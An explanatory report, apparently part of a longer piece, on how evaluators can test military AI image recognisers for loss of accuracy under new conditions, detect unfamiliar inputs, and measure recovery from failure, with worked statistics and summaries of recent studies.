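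On the new data, the program's accuracy was 25 percent, while its confidence in its own answers was 90 percent. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning that most of the answers were wrong. The two figures in the headline don't show a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25 percent. Defense One reports that the program had done well under the original conditions but gives no figure, so readers can't calculate the size of the fall from the article. The article also doesn't give the number of images.

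The cause is also uncertain, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told the outlet that models become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. That explanation is plausible here, but this test cannot confirm it. It would also be hard to act on, since pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians.

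### Designing the test

A contractor who sets aside a random tenth of the images for testing will usually get a score that is too high. Two frames that a drone records a second apart are almost the same picture, and a random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives the same warning about radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping all images from a given condition out of training and testing on those. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, recommends this to Pentagon evaluators. For the invented drone, the contractor would train one version without snow images and test it on snow, then do the same for dusk and for each province.

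The meaning of a test score depends on what the tester kept out of the training data. *AerialDojo-200K* (2026), a benchmark for drones that search for objects, has 42 scenes, 21 for training and 21 that the model has not seen. Each type of scene appears in both halves, so the benchmark measures performance in new places but not in new kinds of place. It also allows developers to adapt a model on 20 percent of the tasks in the unseen scenes before testing it on the rest. A score after adaptation is useful to a unit that has had time to collect local data, but not to one that has just arrived.

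A test set becomes less useful once the developer has seen it, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators not to reuse it and suggests that the developer deliver the model so that the evaluator can run the test privately. It also recommends asking developers to predict their score beforehand. A large gap between the prediction and the result may mean that the model has memorised its training data.

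Testers look for the cause of a drop in performance by changing one factor at a time from a baseline. With ten factors at five settings each, this takes 41 conditions: the baseline and four alternatives for each factor. They then test pairs of factors, because factors can interact. Suppose dusk and haze each lower the drone's recall from 0.95 to 0.90 on their own. If the losses added up, recall in a hazy dusk would be 0.85, but testers might measure 0.55.

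Testing every pair of changes separately would take another 720 conditions. But each flight combines settings of all ten factors, which tests 45 pairs at once, so a well-chosen set of a few dozen flights can include every pair of settings at least once. These flights can reveal where performance breaks down, but they are too few to measure how often, and they may miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine.

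MIT Lincoln Laboratory also recommends plotting performance against distance from the training data, to show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. This distance is obvious for a camera angle, but for snow or a new sensor, testers have to use a statistical measure of the difference between two datasets or have specialists design one. Blurring stored images is cheaper than flying in fog, but the results are hard to relate to real visibility, so the laboratory recommends varying the real conditions too where possible.

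Flights are expensive, so testers should concentrate them where the training data are sparse. If the drone's contractor had 9,000 desert images and 40 snow images, another hundred flights over the desert would add little. But a model can also perform poorly in conditions that are common in its training data. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, a study funded by the US Army's research laboratory, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Google's image generator Imagen 3 to make 5,453 aerial pictures covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. They tested three detector designs, each trained separately on three sets of real images. All nine resulting detectors scored more than one percentage point below their own average in urban scenes, and seven did so in industrial scenes. Yet Panev and colleagues note that one of the training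 sets, DOTAv2, contains too many sunny urban scenes, so a tester who looked only where the data were sparse would have missed the weakness in urban scenes.

Generated images are an easy way to look for conditions in which a detector performs poorly, but a poor basis for a final score. After Panev and colleagues added a few thousand real images of the scenes their detector handled badly to the training data, its performance on the generated images improved by up to 13 percentage points. Real streets may differ from those images in ways that affect detection.

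Finally, testers should report the worst condition beside the average. Suppose the invented drone has a recall of 0.95 in desert and 0.60 in snow, and that 80 percent of the vehicles in the test set are in desert. Average recall is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

If the force deploys the drone where 80 percent of the vehicles are in snow, average recall becomes

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67.

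The drone now misses 33 vehicles in 100 instead of 12, although its performance in each condition is unchanged. A commander given only the overall figure of 0.88 could not foresee this, but one given the figure for each condition could calculate the average for any mix of desert and snow. That average cannot fall below the lowest figure, 0.60, but this limit does not apply to jungle.

Each separate figure needs enough data. If the test set contained 200 vehicles in desert and 50 in snow, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.03 either way for the desert figure and 0.14 for the snow figure. Testers who sample conditions in the proportions they expect will measure the rare ones least precisely, so they should oversample those conditions and reweight the results afterwards.

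### What a run without failures proves

Recall describes frequent errors. A test may produce no rare and serious failures, such as labelling an ambulance as a tank, and testers then need to know how much they can conclude from that.

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

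(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

A hundred trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 3 percent, and 300 trials bound it at about 1 percent. The approximation is slightly cautious, since the exact bound for 100 trials is 2.95 percent. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials. The three billion failure-free hours in the airliner calculation come from the same reasoning, with hours in place of trials.

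The bound holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a failure, 240 in desert and 60 in snow. The rule gives a bound of 1 percent across all the trials, but the 60 snow trials alone only show that the failure rate in snow is below about 5 percent. If the rate were 5 percent in snow and zero in desert, the rate across the test mix would be 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent, which is consistent with the overall bound. In a deployment with 80 percent snow, the rate would be 0.8 × 5 = 4 percent, four times the reported bound. The rule gives no bound for jungle, where the drone was not tested.

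Under the rule, establishing a 1 percent bound separately for each of the 41 one-factor conditions would take 12,300 trials in total, all without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 consecutive frames of one parked truck are closer to a single trial than to 300.

This limits the value of a successful field demonstration. The Pentagon grades the readiness of new technology from 1 to 9, and a prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that an AI model can reach that level and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. Their example is a vision model trained mostly on desert images that has to work in jungle. By the rule above, even after twenty desert runs without a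 failure, the failure rate in the desert could still be as high as about 14 percent (for so few trials the exact formula is better than 3 / n).

### Losses measured in overhead imagery

Recent research on radar and aerial images gives some idea of how large the losses are. Shaya separated one of the factors that the Air Force's test had changed together. The data were radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles, meaning how steeply the radar looks down: 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained a standard image network on every possible selection of one, two or three angles and tested it on the angles left out, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Networks that had learned from one angle identified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly at that same angle. On the angles left out, the average depended mainly on the gap to the nearest training angle:

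| Gap to nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Range across tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% | 37–73% |
| 30 degrees | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45 degrees | 26% | 22–30% |

Guessing at random would be right 2.5 percent of the time. A change of angle alone can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, at least in radar images and with this little training data, though that does not prove that angle caused the Air Force program's failure. The steepest view was the hardest, and even the best network was only 42 percent accurate at 60 degrees.

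Adding more training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only on images at 30 degrees scored 71 percent, and one trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64 percent. A contractor's claim to have trained on "diverse" data is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of images taken in conditions close to those of use. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help with much larger datasets.

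A related experiment imitates a military reference library with gaps. Shaya trained the network on images of all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees, but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network identified those 30 types correctly 69 percent of the time and the other ten only 9 percent of the time. Accuracy on the ten was higher, at 22 percent, when the network was trained without any images at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that the network came to associate steep views with the 30 types. It mistook vehicles from the other ten for one of the 30 in 90 percent of cases. If all 40 types were equally common, average accuracy would be about 54 percent, which would hide how rarely the network recognised a quarter of them. Evaluators should therefore ask for results by vehicle type within each condition.

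A change of scene reduced accuracy even more. Shaya trained networks on radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new scenes. To find out why, Shaya trained other networks on images with a square over the vehicle blanked out. These networks still scored 75.6 percent in the training scenes, so they could often identify the vehicle from the background alone. They scored only 6.9 percent in the new scenes, where the relation between background and label was different.

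Networks that saw only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, 8 points higher than those that saw the whole image. The background was therefore misleading the network, but removing it recovered only a small part of the loss. Some background remained inside the square, and the vehicles may look different on radar in a cluttered scene. These control experiments require only two extra training runs per setting, and they give testers some of the knowledge about a model's decisions that Porter and colleagues wanted them to have.

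Weather has a similar effect in simulated camera images. For *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues from several institutions, including West Point, used a drone simulator to make 1,000 training images of a city in each of six kinds of weather. They trained one detector on each set and tested all six on three sets of images with several kinds of weather at once. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

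| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Falling leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

All six detectors performed worse on the mixed-weather sets, and the one trained on clear weather declined the most on every set. On the hardest set, 84 percent of its detections were wrong. Each of the other detectors was trained mainly on one kind of bad weather, with low levels of the others, and this seems to have given them some protection against mixtures. The scores on familiar weather come from only 100 images each, and simulated fog may not affect a camera the way real fog does.

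Vehicle detectors can perform worse on real aerial images when the location changes. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained four detectors on images of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on images of Utah at the same ground resolution. The detectors scored between 53 and 63 on AP50, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 100. When the researchers trained the same designs with generated images in the style of Utah, the scores rose by 6 to 16 points. This suggests that moving between two peaceful, English-speaking regions had lowered the detectors' scores by at least that much.

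General-purpose models have so far done poorly on overhead images, even though they were trained on huge collections of images. Fang and colleagues tested three open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever object a user describes in words, and these scored only 9 to 18 in Utah. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that such detectors do far worse on dense satellite scenes than on a clean aerial benchmark, though part of the gap may arise because the satellite scenes are harder for any model. Panev and colleagues had two models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Moondream 2, draw boxes around vehicles in real aerial photographs. Human checkers approved between 48 and 69 percent of the boxes, depending on the city. All of these models are at least a year old. Newer ones may do better, but an evaluator would need to confirm that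 with a test on overhead images.

Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with the National Academies committee about how much a network can do outside its training data. These results favour the committee's milder claim, because the radar network was right nine times as often as chance in the new scenes, so some of what it had learned carried over. But an accuracy of 23 percent is useless for choosing targets, so for that purpose both claims lead to the same decision.

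### Does familiar accuracy predict unfamiliar accuracy?

Testing in new conditions would matter less if a model's score on familiar data predicted its score elsewhere. There is some evidence that it can. When researchers plot many models on a graph, with familiar accuracy on one axis and accuracy on shifted data on the other, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes many examples of this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, in image recognition. If f is a model's familiar accuracy and s its accuracy on the shifted data, the line is

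s ≈ a + b · f,

and anyone who knows a and b can estimate s without a new test.

To estimate a and b for snow, a military evaluator needs results from many models already tested on labelled snow images. The fitted line could then save some effort when the contractor delivers version 12 of the detector, but it can't predict performance in a condition for which nobody has test data. Even when the line fits well, a model can sit exactly on it and still lose 35 points in the snow.

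Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also do worse on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, but was a less reliable clue in the shifted test data. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit even those, the models with higher familiar accuracy tended to do worse on the shifted data. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, they tended to do better, as usual. The reversal also occurred with satellite images. Military data is likely to contain both wrong labels and unreliable clues, because analysts sometimes mislabel vehicles and a type of tank may appear in the training images against only one kind of ground.

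Studies of overhead imagery show a similar problem. Ngu and colleagues found that a detector trained on clear weather scored 0.68 on familiar data, while one trained on fog scored 0.67. On the hardest mixed set, the clear-weather detector scored 0.15 and the fog detector 0.31. The familiar scores are not exactly comparable because each detector was tested on its own kind of weather, but an evaluator who relied on them would have chosen the clear-weather detector, which did worse on the mixed set.

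Visual similarity to the new conditions did not reliably predict performance either. Ngu and colleagues measured how much each training set differed from the mixed-weather images and identified fog as especially distant, yet the fog detector did nearly as well as the best detector on two of the three mixed sets. A plot of performance against distance can therefore mislead if the distance measure is poor.

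Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On the familiar split of the vehicle data, the photograph-trained network scored 90.8 percent and SARATR-X scored 91.3 percent. When they were trained on the simple scenes and tested in the new ones, they scored 22.8 and 16.8 percent. The developers of the benchmark had found the opposite order in their own scene-change test, with 16.5 percent for the photograph-trained network and 19.5 percent for SARATR-X. Shaya concludes that the order depends on how developers train the models, so an evaluator choosing between two such models would need to test the versions the contractors deliver, in the scenes where the force will use them.

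## Can the system recognise an unfamiliar input?

If the system flags an unfamiliar input, an error does less harm because the operator can check or ignore the label. A low confidence score would be the simplest flag, but classifiers can give high scores even when they are usually wrong, because of how they calculate confidence. The Air Force targeting program, for example, had a confidence of 90 percent when it was right about 25 percent of the time.

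For each picture x, the network produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the confidence is the largest of these. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the labels the model has, so the invented drone's model has to share that total among "truck", "tank" and "car" even when the picture shows a rocket launcher. If the launcher has a truck's chassis and wheels, "truck" may get nearly all of it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck, because nothing in its training required it to learn what sets dogs apart.

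Calibration has an exact definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c.

Testers estimate calibration error by grouping labels with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose half of the drone's labels have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 percent of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 65 percent are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the average calibration error is 7.5 points. A contractor can often reduce the error by dividing all the logits by a constant fitted to images held back from training.

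Even a well-calibrated model may not recognise unfamiliar inputs. A model that gives every label a confidence of 0.92 and is right 92 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator find the 8 percent of labels that are wrong. To flag unfamiliar inputs, a system needs a score that is usually lower for them than for familiar ones.

### How detectors work

A detector calculates a score s(x) for each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest class probability, s(x) = maxₖ pₖ, which needs no extra computation. Li and colleagues consider it still highly competitive, but it does not trigger an alarm for the rocket launcher that looks like a truck.

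The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ),

and a lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Suppose a real truck produces logits of 10, 6 and 5 for truck, tank and car, and a rocket launcher produces 4, 0 and −1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both pictures get a confidence of 0.976. Their energies are about −10 and −4, and a threshold between those values separates them. This works only if unfamiliar pictures produce smaller logits, which they need not do.

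Other detectors measure distance in the model's feature space. Just before the logits, the network represents the picture as a list of numbers called features, e(x). The developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean features μₖ for each label and a covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −minₖ (e(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μₖ).

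The matrix C⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among trucks and an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 10 is ordinary for the first feature but extreme for the second. A simpler alternative is to measure the distance to the nearest training images.

An ensemble consists of several versions of a model, usually trained from different random starting points. With M versions, their disagreement is

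D(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

where pₘ is the set of probabilities from version m, p̄ is their average, and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two versions both give "truck" and "tank" a probability of one half. The picture is ambiguous, but D is zero. If one version gives all the probability to "truck" and the other gives it all to "tank", the average is the same, but D is ln 2, or about 0.69. The cost is that five versions need about five times as much computation on the drone.

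Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. The developer sets aside n familiar images that the model did not train on. For a new image x, the system then calculates

q(x) = (1 + number of those images with a score no higher than s(x)) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if q(x) is at most α. With 99 images and α at 0.05, the alarm sounds if no more than four of the 99 look as strange as the new one. A familiar image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it triggers an alarm at most 5 percent of the time.

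This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the set-aside images and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Images from one flight generally don't match those from the next, so the guarantee may fail even before it snows. It also sets no minimum for how many unfamiliar inputs the system catches. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the guarantee and catch about one rocket launcher in twenty. Under the same assumption, another version of the method outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α. *InFeR* (2025) applies conformal prediction to robot navigation and evaluates its detector at a range of α values, which gives an evaluator more information than a result at one setting.

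### Measures and false alarms

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

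Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95 percent (FPR95), whose name can mislead. Li and colleagues, the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) and *OODD* (2025) all use "positive" to mean familiar. Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. An operator would call that share the miss rate, and the false alarm rate is fixed at 5 percent. If a contractor uses "positive" to mean unfamiliar, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Evaluators need to ask which meaning the contractor uses.

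Even a detector that does well on either version can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the drone takes 10,000 images, of which 1 percent are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar images and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones.

| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

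Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are right. At ten images a second, the drone would take these pictures in under 17 minutes, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. An operator would probably stop paying attention. In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share t of them and flags a share f of familiar inputs, the proportion of correct alarms is

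πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

In this example, f would have to fall to just under 1 percent for half of the alarms to be right. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how well the detector performs at that setting.

The same detector is more useful when many images become unfamiliar at once. If snow makes half of the 10,000 images unfamiliar, the detector raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones. The share of images with an alarm rises from 6 percent to 50 percent, so the operator can tell that something has changed without trusting any single alarm. Slower changes are harder to notice this way. The National Academies committee gives as examples dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes gradually changing in satellite images.

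### Results close to the training data and far from it

Researchers divide unfamiliar inputs into far ones, which look very different from the training data, and near ones, which resemble it. For the drone, a picture of the open sea would be far and a rocket launcher on a truck chassis would be near. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses a model trained on images and text. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts.

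| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 kinds of object) | NINCO (other objects) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures (surfaces and patterns) | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 other classes) | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 99.97% | 0.01% |
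| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Far | 100% | 0% |

In the NINCO test, the detector missed 61 percent of the unfamiliar images despite an AUROC of 84 percent. With that miss rate, the detector on the drone would catch 39 of the 100 unfamiliar images and still raise 495 false alarms, so only 7 percent of its alarms would be right. Many of the unfamiliar inputs that matter to a military evaluator resemble familiar ones, since a new enemy vehicle usually looks a lot like an old one.

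Detection methods show the same divide on medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), twelve methods all scored above 97 on far images in one set of tests, but between 39 and 95 on near images. Testing only on far images would show almost no difference between the methods. These scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, so they are not comparable with the AUROC figures above.

A method can do well on far inputs and poorly on near ones. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that G-ODIN did best on far images when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, but worst on near images for every dataset in the comparison. Researchers also disagree about which inputs are near. *OODD* classes iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far from ImageNet, while the survey of CLIP-like models classes it as near. An evaluator should therefore look at the results for each dataset, not only at a paper's "near" average.

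### What theory allows

More training data does not guarantee that a system will detect unfamiliar inputs well. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a method trained only on familiar examples can detect unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some method's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

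They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A rocket launcher under a canvas cover may produce exactly the same picture as a covered truck, and no detector can tell identical pictures apart. They also proved that it can be impossible even without overlap. Suppose the contractor's images come from altitudes of 100, 200, 300 metres and so on, up to 1,000. The familiar range might be everything from 100 to 1,000 metres, or only narrow bands around those ten heights. The images fit both possibilities, so deciding whether 550 metres is familiar requires an assumption about the gaps between the heights.

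Detection becomes possible under suitable assumptions. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), includes a positive result for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. It also concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a stronger negative result. They disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap may not be enough even if the method can collect as many examples as it needs in each case. But suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept an input x if

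minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ τ,

where the xᵢ are the training examples, and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none lies that close to a training example. At first it rejects many familiar inputs too, but these errors become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

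Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible when the task is to tell photographs of surfaces from photographs of objects, but it is risky to assume in war, where an opponent may disguise a launcher as a truck to make an unfamiliar input resemble a familiar one.

### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

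Li and colleagues object to the scores themselves. The highest class probability and the energy score measure how strongly the model favours its known labels, while feature distance measures how unusual the model's representation of an input is. None of these is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fully correct this mismatch.

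Their simplest experiment shows how a network's features can fail to preserve a difference between inputs. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Low confidence can also mean that a familiar picture is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, such detectors also accepted over 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models.

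The usual remedies helped only partly. Larger models trained on more data did better, but any detector using features from the largest model in the study, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5 percent on a difficult test. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as training data grow even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with one such method, detection got worse as the training set grew.

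Li and colleagues also tried adding an "anything else" label. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection on most tests of new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes in altered conditions. That would make it a poor choice for a drone in snow, where a correct label is usually better than an alarm. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or flag it.

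One reply is that some bad results come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and the model had trained on memos. When Balachandran retrained the model without them, the score rose to 0.911. But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors without those examples did not match it.

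Another reply is that an operator mainly needs to know when a label is wrong, not where the picture came from. If so, low confidence on an ambiguous familiar picture is a useful warning, even though Li and colleagues count it as an error. The rocket launcher confidently labelled "truck" is a problem on either view. Detecting wrong labels and detecting unfamiliar inputs also need different tools. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did less well at detecting a model's errors. An evaluator should specify which of the two the alarm is meant to detect.

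### Language models

An ordinary question to a language model can require information the model doesn't have. Suppose a staff officer asks an assistant how much fuel a battalion had this morning. The wording is familiar, so a detector for unusual inputs would not flag the question, but the answer is not in the training data. The important question is then whether the model's confidence is low when its answer is likely to be wrong.

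Unfamiliar text can also be difficult to detect. Li and colleagues trained BART, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3 percent of familiar examples. They then tested whether detectors based on the model's confidence could flag sentence pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples, the detectors also accepted more than 95 percent of the SNLI pairs and more than 92 percent of the QNLI pairs, about as many as random scores would. SNLI uses the same task as the training data, so many of BART's answers there may still have been correct. BART is also much smaller than current models and was used here as a three-label classifier, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern assistant would handle the fuel question.

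An evaluator can test such an assistant with a mixture of questions it can and cannot answer from the material it has. The scoring matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score only when

p > w / (1 + w).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, w, is zero, guessing can only raise a model's expected score, so a developer who tunes a model to that test will produce one that guesses. Raising w to 9 means that answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident.

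Suppose two hypothetical assistants are each given 1,000 questions. Assistant A answers 900 and gets 810 right, while assistant B answers 600 and gets 588 right. With no penalty for errors, A scores 810 and B scores 588. If each wrong answer loses 9 points (w = 9), A scores 0 and B scores 480. The evaluator should set w according to the harm a wrong answer would do, and should also report how many questions each assistant declined, because an assistant can be safe but useless if it answers almost nothing.

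Asking a model the same question several times is an easy substitute for an ensemble. Varying answers are a warning sign, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Choosing the unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several ways an input can be unfamiliar, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover. For the invented drone, these cases might be ships, trucks in snow, and the urban scenes in which detectors do badly despite plenty of training images. An out-of-distribution detector that flags ships may not help with the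 other two.

Within each group, the evaluator should focus on inputs that closely resemble familiar ones and on those that would do the most harm if misclassified, such as an ambulance of an unfamiliar design that the model might label as a military truck. The test also needs familiar but difficult images, such as trucks half hidden by trees, because using only easy ones would make the false alarm rate look too low. Some changes, such as light snow, don't affect the correct label, so the evaluator has to decide before the test whether an alarm in these cases counts as a success or a false alarm.

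The developer should not choose the test inputs, because a detector can do well on the unfamiliar inputs its developer prepared for and badly on others. The network that flagged bottles but not hamsters would have looked excellent in a test of bottles and cans. Published methods may have a similar weakness. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment. The contractor should not see the unfamiliar images before the test.

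Independent testers still need to know what data the model was trained on, or they could repeat the mistake with the memos and count a familiar class as unfamiliar. Balachandran proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the main model. If a classifier trained on labelled examples separates the "unfamiliar" class almost perfectly but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65, the class may have been in the training data. In a controlled trial, the check identified 18 of 20 contaminated tests and falsely flagged one of 32 clean ones. It cannot replace access to the training data, because it can also flag a class that is new but very hard to detect.

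The contractor should fix the alarm threshold before the test, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and the drone will use only one. The number of test images limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate the detection and false alarm rates. If the detector flags 90 of 100 rocket launchers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points. By the 3 / n rule, about 300 independent familiar images with no alarms would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the false alarm rate is below about 1 percent.

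## How is recovery from failure measured?

A warning about an unfamiliar input limits the harm only if someone or something then restores the system to normal operation. Recovery can mean any of three processes. In automatic recovery, the model's output returns to normal once a disturbance ends, as when the hypothetical drone finds its trucks again after four seconds of glare. In self-correction, the model detects its own mistake and fixes it. In repair, people replace, reprogram or retrain the model and put the system back into use.

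Good results for one process are no evidence about the others. The drone could recover from glare in a second but need three weeks of retraining before it can work in snow.

### The resilience curve

Engineers describe recovery by plotting performance against time. The plot, called a resilience curve, starts at the normal level, drops when something goes wrong and rises again as the system recovers. Write P₀ for the normal level, or baseline, and P(t) for performance at time t. Evaluators can take four measures from the curve:

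- the depth of the drop, which is P₀ minus the lowest value of P(t);
- the time to recover, from the start of the drop until performance is back within a stated tolerance of the baseline and stays there;
- the level regained, which may be lower than the baseline;
- the lost performance, which is the area between the baseline and the curve,

∫ (P₀ − P(t)) dt.

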